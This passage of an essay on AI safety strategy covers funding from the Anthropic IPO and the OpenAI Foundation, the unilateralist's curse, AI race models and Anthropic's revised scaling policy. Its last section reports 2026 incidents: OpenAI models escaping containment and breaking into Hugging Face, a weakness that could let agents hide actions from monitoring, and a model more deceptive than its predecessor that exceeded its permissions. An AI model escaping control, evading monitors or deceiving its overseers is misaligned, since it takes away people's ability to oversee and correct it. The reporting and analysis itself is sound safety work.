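If there is a 30% chance that such a period comes, lasts long enough to be useful and leaves donors with access to the best models, saving a dollar is worthwhile only if it will then buy more than three times as much research as it would today. AI labour could easily be cheap enough for that. But the best models may be unreleased, and labs will want the same chips to improve their own systems. People would still have to check the results, and Zvi reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. The prospect justifies keeping a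 reserve, especially for a funder that can agree on access with a lab in advance, but it is a weak reason to delay grants to people who can do the work now.

### The money on its way

The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion, about a tenth of its assets, but has set no deadline for spending it. The commitment also covers other causes, including life science and community programmes. Manifund's estimate of the Foundation's AI safety spending in 2026 is $250 million, or 1% of the commitment, which is well below the lowest rate that Cook and Corlouer recommended for money meant for AI risk. The Foundation's board overlaps heavily with OpenAI's, so the Foundation is unlikely to fund anyone who wants to restrict the company.

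Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 may release money sooner. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own.

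Most of this money is not yet available. A lock-up agreement stops existing shareholders from selling for a fixed period after a listing. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the first release dates from the prospectus, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives later ones from a version published before Anthropic enlarged the offering. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes the extra rules for employees, and Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* describes the extra rules for the co-founders.

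| Date | What shareholders may sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million shares. Employees may sell 10% of their holdings |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million more, as small shareholders' lock-ups begin to end |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million more |
| 19 January and 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million more on each date |
| Two trading days after the 2026 annual results | Up to 1.7 billion more. Employees may sell another 35% |
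| By mid-May 2027 | Up to about 3 billion more |
| Mid-November 2027 | Most of the co-founders' shares |

After the annual results, most employees can sell only under a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. An employee who wants to fund a project in early 2027 may therefore have only the money from the first 10%. Some could borrow against later gifts, or agree to support another donor's cause later if that donor funds AI safety now.

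The co-founders' money is the largest part and comes last. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist before the co-founders can sell most of their shares. Their grants would also face the hiring and adoption delays that made the project in the earlier example finish three months late.

Not all of the money will go to AI safety. KSL reports that charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare also expect donations, and that at least one co-founder will give to a savings programme for American children. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the founders' pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them. It also cites a Financial Times report that more than 60 current and former employees have promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. Anthropic has about 5,300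 employees, so that is roughly one pledge for every ninety employees, though others may give without a public promise.

### Whether the field can use it

Someone has to find projects worth funding, and Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. At $1.85 billion a year, each is responsible for $31 million to $62 million on average. At $5 billion a year with no new staff, each would be responsible for $83 million to $167 million and would have little time for anything except large grants to organisations they already know.

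Coefficient Giving is trying to create more organisations to fund. Project Tailwind, its programme for founders, offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams with strong records. But finding founders takes more staff time per dollar than assessing applications. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals partly to free staff for this work.

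Founders also face some delays that money can't remove. Tsimerman's institute got its first grant quickly, but it still has to hire mathematicians, who will then have to learn a new field. It hopes to have 10 to 30 by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by September. That is quick for a research institute, but on the shortest timelines much of its work would come too late.

In *The Flood*, Leicht doubts that political groups in Washington can use the coming money well. He thinks a handful of advocacy organisations with similar tactics will attract most of it. If they spend it narrowly and visibly, they may provoke opponents and make politicians suspicious of the subject.

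His main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would create a national version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI and strengthen the federal centre that tests AI models. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan.

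Leicht thinks these groups have made two bets. They expect public concern to win them a better law later, and they rely on a broad alliance with labour unions, child safety groups and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in return for narrow safety rules. He calls both bets reasonable but wants donors to fund groups that would bet differently. Shorter timelines weaken the first bet, since a better law in 2029 may arrive too late, but they also leave less time to build the new groups that Leicht wants.

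Leicht admits that he liked the draft bill, and he doubts it would have passed anyway. The episode is good evidence that the main groups share one strategy, but weaker evidence that more money would make them less effective. Public First's record in the midterms shows little sign of a general backlash against safety spending.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

Anthropic's shares reached $115 on their first day of trading and fell below the $83 offering price within a week. The co-founders' pledge was worth $155 billion at $115 a share and $112 billion at $83. The $43 billion difference is more than twenty times what Manifund expects its thirteen funders to give to AI safety in 2026.

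Chen's list of questions for a strategy summit in October 2026 began with the possibility of a much larger fall in funding. If there is a 10% chance that the field's funding falls by 80%, the expected loss is 8%. But if returns to funding are logarithmic, the first dollars matter most, and the risk is as bad as a certain loss of 15%.

One of Chen's commenters suggested that funding would be worth much less after a crash. If so, it makes sense for safety donors to own AI shares, which gain value when AI advances quickly and the money is most useful. This argument holds if the whole industry crashes because progress has slowed, but not if one company collapses while AI keeps advancing. Chen gives the example of the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's chatbot, which would wipe out much of the expected money without making AI any safer.

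Donors who own shares in AI companies also have a conflict of interest if they want AI development to slow down. A 10% fall in the value of the OpenAI Foundation's assets would cost it about as much as its entire $25 billion commitment. An individual Anthropic employee has less reason to worry, because one person's grant will hardly move the share price, but owning shares may still affect which arguments they find convincing. Another of Chen's commenters had met Anthropic employees who thought an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, and the commenter did not know whether they were right. An employee who wants to fund a campaign to pause AI has good reason to sell their shares first, so that the campaign's success would not reduce the money available for later campaigns.

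## The unilateralist's curse

A donor who gives quickly and alone may fund a project that every other funder has turned down. If the project does harm, the others' caution will not have prevented it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning parties can each take an action alone, the most optimistic party decides whether it happens, so such actions happen more often than they should.

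One of their examples comes from Australia, where many people could have released rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so in 1859 because he thought a few rabbits would do little harm. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. His decision was enough to cause this damage, however many other landowners would have decided against releasing rabbits.

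### How honest errors add up

In the paper's model, *N* parties all want what is best for everyone. An action has a true value *V*\*, which nobody knows and which is the same whoever takes the action. Each party's estimate is *V*\* plus an independent random error, and the party acts if its estimate is above zero.

Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single party acts only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If five parties can act, all of them refrain 0.84<sup>5</sup>, or 42%, of the time, so at least one acts 58% of the time. If they took a majority vote instead, the action would go ahead only if at least three made the same mistake, which happens about 3% of the time.

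In general, the chance that someone takes a harmful action is 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. The table applies the same formula to other values and other numbers of parties.

| True value of the action | One party | Five parties | Twenty parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
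| +1 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. With a true value of −1, the five estimates average −1 over many repetitions, but the highest of the five averages about +0.16, and only the highest matters. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

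The chance that someone takes a harmful action depends on the size of the harm relative to the size of the parties' errors. If an action is worth −3 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, five parties will almost never take it. If the standard deviation is 3, at least one of them takes it 58% of the time, and the loss is three times as much. The curse is also weaker if the parties make the same mistakes. Five parties who all trust one flawed report will either all act or all refrain, so the risk is the same as with one party.

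### Three remedies and their costs

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who want to serve the common good, and who could each act alone, should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They suggest three ways to do this: sharing reasons with one another, allowing for the curse in one's own judgement, and deferring to the group.

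The next table compares several versions of these remedies for five parties. The last column gives the average gain per proposal, assuming that proposals' values are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so that good and bad proposals are equally common. Parties who always knew the true value would gain 0.40.

| How the five parties decide | Action worth −1 goes ahead | Action worth +1 goes ahead | Average gain |
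|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% | 0.21 |
| One party decides for all | 16% | 84% | 0.28 |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.35 |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% | 0.36 |

Sharing information does best in the table, but it takes time, and the parties may not know who else could act. The information itself can also be dangerous to share. If scientists accidentally made an airborne form of HIV, they couldn't consult every other laboratory about whether to publish without revealing what they had made. People may also still disagree after hearing all the evidence, because they started with different beliefs.

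Parties who can't communicate can still allow for the curse if each asks what the action would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. A party's decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else has refrained, which is a sign that their estimates were low. Under the assumptions behind the table, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two parties should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. For five, the threshold is about 1.13.

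*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives a simpler illustration. Suppose five parties can each take an action that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Each sees a light, green for good and red for bad, that is right 75% of the time. If everyone who sees green acts, the action goes ahead in 76% of the bad cases. The best rule is for each party that sees green to act only about 43% of the time. Bad actions then go ahead 43% of the time and good ones 86%, and the average gain rises from 0.12 to 0.21.

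With this remedy, everyone may hold back from something good. With a threshold of 1.13, a group of five takes an action worth +0.5 only 78% of the time, whereas it would almost always do so if each party followed its own estimate. To use the remedy, the parties also need to know roughly how many others could act and how large the errors in their estimates are.

People seem to be bad at this kind of correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers had to allow for what a seller's willingness to sell revealed about an item. They bid 3.78 on average when a rational buyer would have bid about 3.00. In a version where failing to make this correction leads people to bid too little, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1.00. When there was nothing to correct for, their bids were almost exactly right. Buying an item differs from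 judging the common good, but these results suggest that a similar correction may not come naturally there either.

People can defer to the group without changing their minds, or in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest party decides would remove the curse, though nobody would accept it and the tallest party might have poor judgement. Existing institutions can do better. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

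Majority voting is another option, but someone has to decide who votes. If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes people who thought the action so harmful that they never developed the means to take it, as well as the millions of people it might affect. A party that intends to act whatever the result may also still want to take part in the vote. National laws can stop individuals from acting alone, but countries can then face the same problem, since the country with the most favourable view of the action will be the first to permit it.

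### When anyone can block

The curse works in reverse if an action needs everyone's agreement. Suppose any of five parties can veto an action, and each misjudges whether it is beneficial or harmful 16% of the time. All five approve an action worth +1 only 42% of the time, and an action worth −1 about once in ten thousand cases. If the two kinds of action are equally likely, the average gain is 0.21, the same as when anyone can act alone.

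The paper's examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Some vetoes protect national interests, but others may reflect an honest and unusually pessimistic view of what a resolution would do. Under the principle of conformity, a party that alone opposes a proposal should be slower to block it, because the others may have seen something it missed.

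A rule that prevents one version of the curse can create the other. If five countries agree that none of them may release particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet unless all five consent, they prevent a reckless release, but one country can also block a useful one. A majority vote avoids both problems if every country accepts the result.

### Honest disagreement and conflicting interests

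In both the unilateralist's curse and a prisoner's dilemma, someone acts when it would have been better if nobody had, but the causes differ. The curse arises among parties who have the same aims but disagree about the facts, while a prisoner's dilemma arises from conflicting interests, even if the parties agree about every fact.

One way to tell them apart is to imagine that everyone learns the true value of the action. If five parties care only about the common good and learn that the action's value to it is −1, they will all refrain. In Grace's game of two players deciding whether to build a weapon, perfect information changes nothing, because each still gains by building.

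The remedies differ for the same reason. Better evidence, pooled estimates and a habit of deference can remove the curse without the threat of punishment. Players in a prisoner's dilemma might all vote for restraint and then all break their promise, so they need inspections, penalties or some other change in what they gain by cheating. Penalties could do harm in the unilateralist's curse, because they would discourage good actions along with bad ones.

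Many real cases involve both problems. A company that would profit from an action may honestly overestimate its benefit to everyone else. If each of the five parties in the example overestimates by 0.5 on average, the chance that at least one takes the harmful action rises from 58% to 84%. Sharing evidence helps with the random errors, but all the parties may still be biased by their own interests.

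Barnett draws the distinction for AI companies in a discussion of *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. He argues that they appear to race mainly because they disagree about the risks and benefits, since a disaster would kill their own staff too. But shared danger doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because the companies can still compete for profits and power that only the winner would get.

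### When independent action is better

The curse matters little if an action is clearly good. At least one of five independent parties is almost certain to take an action worth +1, while a single decision-maker misses it 16% of the time. So whether independence is harmful overall depends on what people usually propose. If proposals are worth +1 on average and vary as before, about 84% of them are good. Letting anyone act then gains 1.03 per proposal, compared with 0.98 from leaving every decision to one party. A majority vote does slightly better, at 1.05, but the effort of organising one may outweigh the gain.

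Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks society already deals with the problem in many cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Most entrepreneurs overestimate their chances, but society benefits from the few who succeed. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

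A more serious worry is that deference will silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably opposed doing so. If he had followed the result of an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet. The 2013 version of the paper acknowledges that the principle also seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and given up his work on the solar system.

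*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to their friends to the threat of losing their jobs or being imprisoned, and that a general rule of conformity would add to that pressure and slow progress. The post names several people who did great good by acting against the majority, including Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. It recommends arguing about an action's specific harms instead of appealing to the curse.

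Bostrom and colleagues anticipate much of this. They suggest that people may remember brave successes better than failures, and that if conformity was once excessive, the curse may have helped to balance it. They concede that removing the curse while leaving excessive conformity could make matters worse. They also worry about helping groups that are already powerful. For example, if the bosses in a criminal cartel became less willing to leave it, everyone else would suffer.

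The model also doesn't fit many of the famous dissenters, because they didn't share the aims of the people they defied. One comment on the post makes this point about Galileo and Ellsberg. Officials who had helped run the Vietnam War had their own reasons to keep the Pentagon Papers secret, so their silence was poor evidence that publication would harm the public. Even the paper suggests that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included outsiders.

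The objection is strongest for actions that people can reverse. A hospital that tries handwashing and finds it useless can stop, but nobody can take back a published recipe for a weapon. Dissenters can also argue in public without acting alone, or as another comment puts it, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A majority is not always wise, according to the same comment. If 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, their agreement is worth little more than the guru's own view. The curse is therefore a better reason to consult others before an irreversible act than to stop criticising their beliefs.

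### What other donors' refusals reveal

Funders face the same problem when any of them can pay for a risky project. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) points out that a donor's money makes the difference only if nobody else would have funded the project. If the others know something the donor doesn't, their refusal should make the project look worse.

How much other funders' refusals should lower a donor's opinion of a project depends on why they refused. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and each funder who assesses it is right 84% of the time. A donor who likes the project should think it 84% likely to be good. If another funder independently assessed it and said no, the two judgements cancel out, and the chance falls to 50%. If there was only a 50% chance that the other funder assessed the project, and they would otherwise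 have declined without assessing it, the project is still 77% likely to be good. Four refusals of that kind lower the figure to 45%, provided that the funders didn't copy one another.

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* gives examples from a volunteer grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed. Some applicants had taken earlier grants and reported no results. Another funder had serious doubts about one project leader's competence in a sensitive field. New donors often couldn't learn such things, because the information was private or would have taken too long to write up. Several donors said they had funded projects quickly because they were confident the fund would have supported them, but in several of those cases the fund had already rejected the project.

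But a funder may refuse a project for reasons unrelated to its merit, as when a conservative policy group is a poor fit for Good Ventures. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes a regrantor's experience distributing money through Manifund. Some of the projects were hard to pay for with charitable funds, and three recipients asked for money only because the regrantor had encouraged them. In those three cases, the absence of other funders is almost no evidence about quality. Established funders can also be wrong. The Long-Term Future Fund volunteer once hesitated over warning signs in an applicant's record. Another funder paid for the work, and none of the worries appears to have come true.

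Stein-Perlman's usual remedy is to ask other grantmakers what they know. A donor in a hurry can still send a short message asking whether they assessed the project and whether they think it could do harm. Their answer matters most when the project could do much worse than waste money. A commenter on the volunteer's post imagines 100 projects, of which one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest achieve nothing. Funding all of them gains 600, so a donor can be bold. If two are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, funding everything loses 1,000, and finding the three harmful projects is worth more than finding the two best.

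## Why labs that warn of the danger keep building

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought advanced AI could be very dangerous, and decided to build it themselves. People who want to start an AI lab can ask for advice, just as a donor who is unsure about a risky project can ask other grantmakers, but they don't need anyone else to agree.

### "Better us than others"

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its AI model should behave, calls the decision to build AI a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety. OpenAI gave a related reason in its 2018 Charter, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society because advocating for good policy and safety would not be enough.

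Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds a scientific reason for building the largest models. Some serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expects that proving it would require working with them.

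Suppose two labs are equally likely to build the first superhuman AI, and each would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. A more careful lab then joins them, with a 10% risk and the same chance of winning as the others. If its entry changes nothing else, the overall risk falls from 30% to about 23%. But if its entry makes AI arrive sooner, that reduction could disappear. In the earlier illustration about making AI safe, having two years to prepare instead of three lowered the chance of success by six percentage points, almost as much as the seven-point reduction in risk from adding the careful lab.

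The newcomer may also be less careful than it believes. If its true risk is 25%, its arrival lowers the overall risk by less than two percentage points, and even a small increase in speed would cancel that benefit.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter also includes a promise that could reduce the number of labs competing to build AGI. If a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites this clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives.

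OpenAI's promise suits a race where one careful project is clearly ahead. If several labs have an even chance of building AGI within two years, as the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts suggest they might, OpenAI can say that no rival is closer than it is. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that none is.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by its Charter's promise to step aside for a safer rival. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, leaves the promise out. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, takes this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. However, OpenAI still had the Charter on its website two months later.

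Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is broader than the Charter's promise in one respect, since it could apply even when OpenAI is ahead. But he doesn't say what would trigger such a period, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its word.

### Overconfidence and competition

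The unilateralist's curse can affect the decision to found a lab, because any group with enough money and talent can start one, and only groups with a favourable view of their own plans will do so. A single release of Austin's rabbits was enough to do the damage, whereas each new lab adds to the competition and gives the next founders another rival to worry about.

Founders have reasons for optimism that are unrelated to safety. Matuschak's notes on *Core views*, titled *Anthropic*, object that the essay never discusses the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, all of whom he expects to face strong pressure to speed AI up. The company does concede that its work on AI may have biased its expectation of rapid progress. Founders who share a bias would learn more from well-informed people with nothing to gain from the new lab than from one another.

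Competition can keep a lab building AI even if the lab has made no mistake. The lab may believe that the race is harmful and still take part, because if it left, it would lose its influence and the race would continue. Anthropic seems to be in this position. In 2023, it wrote that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but had to prepare for the pace it expected.

### A model of the race

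*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can lead teams to take large risks even if they all want to avoid a disaster. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

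Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams adjust their precautions until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But the chance of disaster also rises by ε if the team wins, or ε/*n* overall. The gain equals the added risk when *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is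 at least *en*.

The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2, meaning the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
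| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more risk. In the simplest case, a team with many rivals is unlikely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the danger its own AI would pose. But more teams reduce the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

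Information also makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut precautions. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes fewer precautions when the runner-up is close. Its level of safety equals its lead in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, it takes a fifth of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

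Frontier labs are probably closest to this last case, because they publish test results and can try one another's products. But the model doesn't show that labs should keep their safety practices secret. The teams in the model can't make promises or check that others keep them, whereas a real lab might take more precautions if it could see that its rivals had done the same. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival would have a similar effect.

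The "better us than others" argument may itself increase enmity. A lab that thinks a rival's success would be almost as bad as a disaster will risk more to win, so the belief that led people to found a careful lab could make it less careful. If two teams know each other's capabilities, raising enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 23% to 42%.

The model treats precautions only as a handicap, though customers may prefer a safer product. It also describes a single contest, with no time for teams to bargain. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models competition between great powers over time. It considers a deal in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the two countries can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.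 The lagging country must stay close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal.

### Whether careful labs made the race worse

Many critics object that safety-minded labs sped up the race they feared, partly by adding competitors. In the race model, when *e* is 1, going from two teams to three raises the risk by 11 to 33 points, which is more than the seven points that the careful newcomer removed in the earlier example. When *e* is 0.5, the increase is 0 to 9 points, so the newcomer could raise or lower the overall risk. These figures give only a sense of scale, because the model assumes that all teams would be equally careful in the same position.

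Anthropic replied in 2023 that it had tried not to speed up AI development. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also generally did not publish its research on making models more capable. However, it began to release Claude once the best public models were closer to it, so its restraint delayed its own product without stopping other developers. This defence is also much weaker now that Anthropic is one of the fastest developers.

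A better reply is that careful labs can change how others behave. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. The company hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks by law.

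The timing suggests that Anthropic had some influence, although it is judging its own record. But the idea did not come only from people who build frontier models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the idea's originators recalls developing and pitching it with METR in 2023. METR could do this without adding a competitor to the race, though it still needed a lab willing to adopt it first.

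If rivals copied Anthropic's policy when it became stricter, they may also copy it when it becomes looser.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

One objection to asking careful labs for more restraint is that strict rules let reckless labs take the lead if only careful ones adopt them. Anthropic now accepts much of this argument. It used to promise that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise.

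Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Its new policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises a delay in only two situations:

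- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

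Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any other situation, but it has not promised to. Its promise for when it is far ahead matters least in the race model, because a team with a large lead already has little reason to cut corners. The promise doesn't apply in a close race, which is far more dangerous. The other promise resembles the middle range of Grace's game, where each player should do whatever the other does. If every lab made that promise, they could all hold back together, but none would have to hold back first.

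Anthropic had other reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. More thorough laboratory studies took so long that better models appeared before the studies ended. Governments had also acted slowly. Some of the safeguards planned for future models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, protecting a model from the most capable national hacking agencies is not currently possible and would probably require government help.

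Anthropic could have nominally kept its pledge by choosing easier safeguards, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at Anthropic when it made its original commitments. The criticism is fair even if the new policy is more realistic. Anthropic dropped the pledge before it faced the situation it feared, so rivals and governments have less reason to rely on labs' future promises.

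There are also good reasons to doubt that strict rules hand the lead to reckless labs. Anthropic introduced its safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons on its own in May 2025, and says the cost to the company was reasonable. A lab can therefore adopt some strict rules and stay at the frontier. If a careful lab did drop out, its rivals might also feel less pressure to hurry. In the earlier example, the lab's departure would do no harm if the other two labs each reduced their own risk by seven points in response.

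A lab that stopped could also give a convincing warning. *Core views* says that if nobody can make advanced AI safe, Anthropic's role would be to gather evidence of this and alert the world. Politicians would find it hard to dismiss a company that had given up most of its income to warn them. But Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests suggests the evidence may not be clear enough in time.

### What happened when labs held back in 2026

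In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work without waiting for rivals to do the same.

| Company and month | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August |
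| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date reported |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it began after a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI used the time to test its defences with teams of AI agents, which found previously unknown ways to escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1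 October. The public did not learn this until OpenAI announced it on 23 October, three weeks later.

The pause led to specific repairs, but outsiders have not confirmed that these were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood, in a pilot review earlier in the year, found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

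Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times reports that a rival gained from the pause, and any gain was probably small. METR's latest chart shows time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. Even if OpenAI had made no progress during the eleven-day pause, a rival on that trend would have lengthened its time horizon by only about 7%.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI, since it had planned to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding product. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its permissions. Astra was not the model involved in the September incident. OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before and said more would follow soon, so it stayed in the market without Astra.

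Cancelling a release also slows a race less than stopping work on a model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants internal development to be safe too, but sets an extremely high bar for models it ships to users. A lab could therefore still use a model for research without releasing it. If AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, that model could help build its successor.

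These cases show that a lab can hold back alone. They are weaker evidence that a lab would do so solely to give society more time, because both companies had urgent security problems and good commercial reasons to fix them. The pauses were also short compared with the time safety research usually takes. A lab three months ahead of its rivals would lose about an eighth of its lead by pausing for eleven days. If it paused for six months while they carried on, it would end up three months behind. If Anthropic were that lab, its promise to delay under its new policy would lapse by about halfway through the six months, when its lead ran out.

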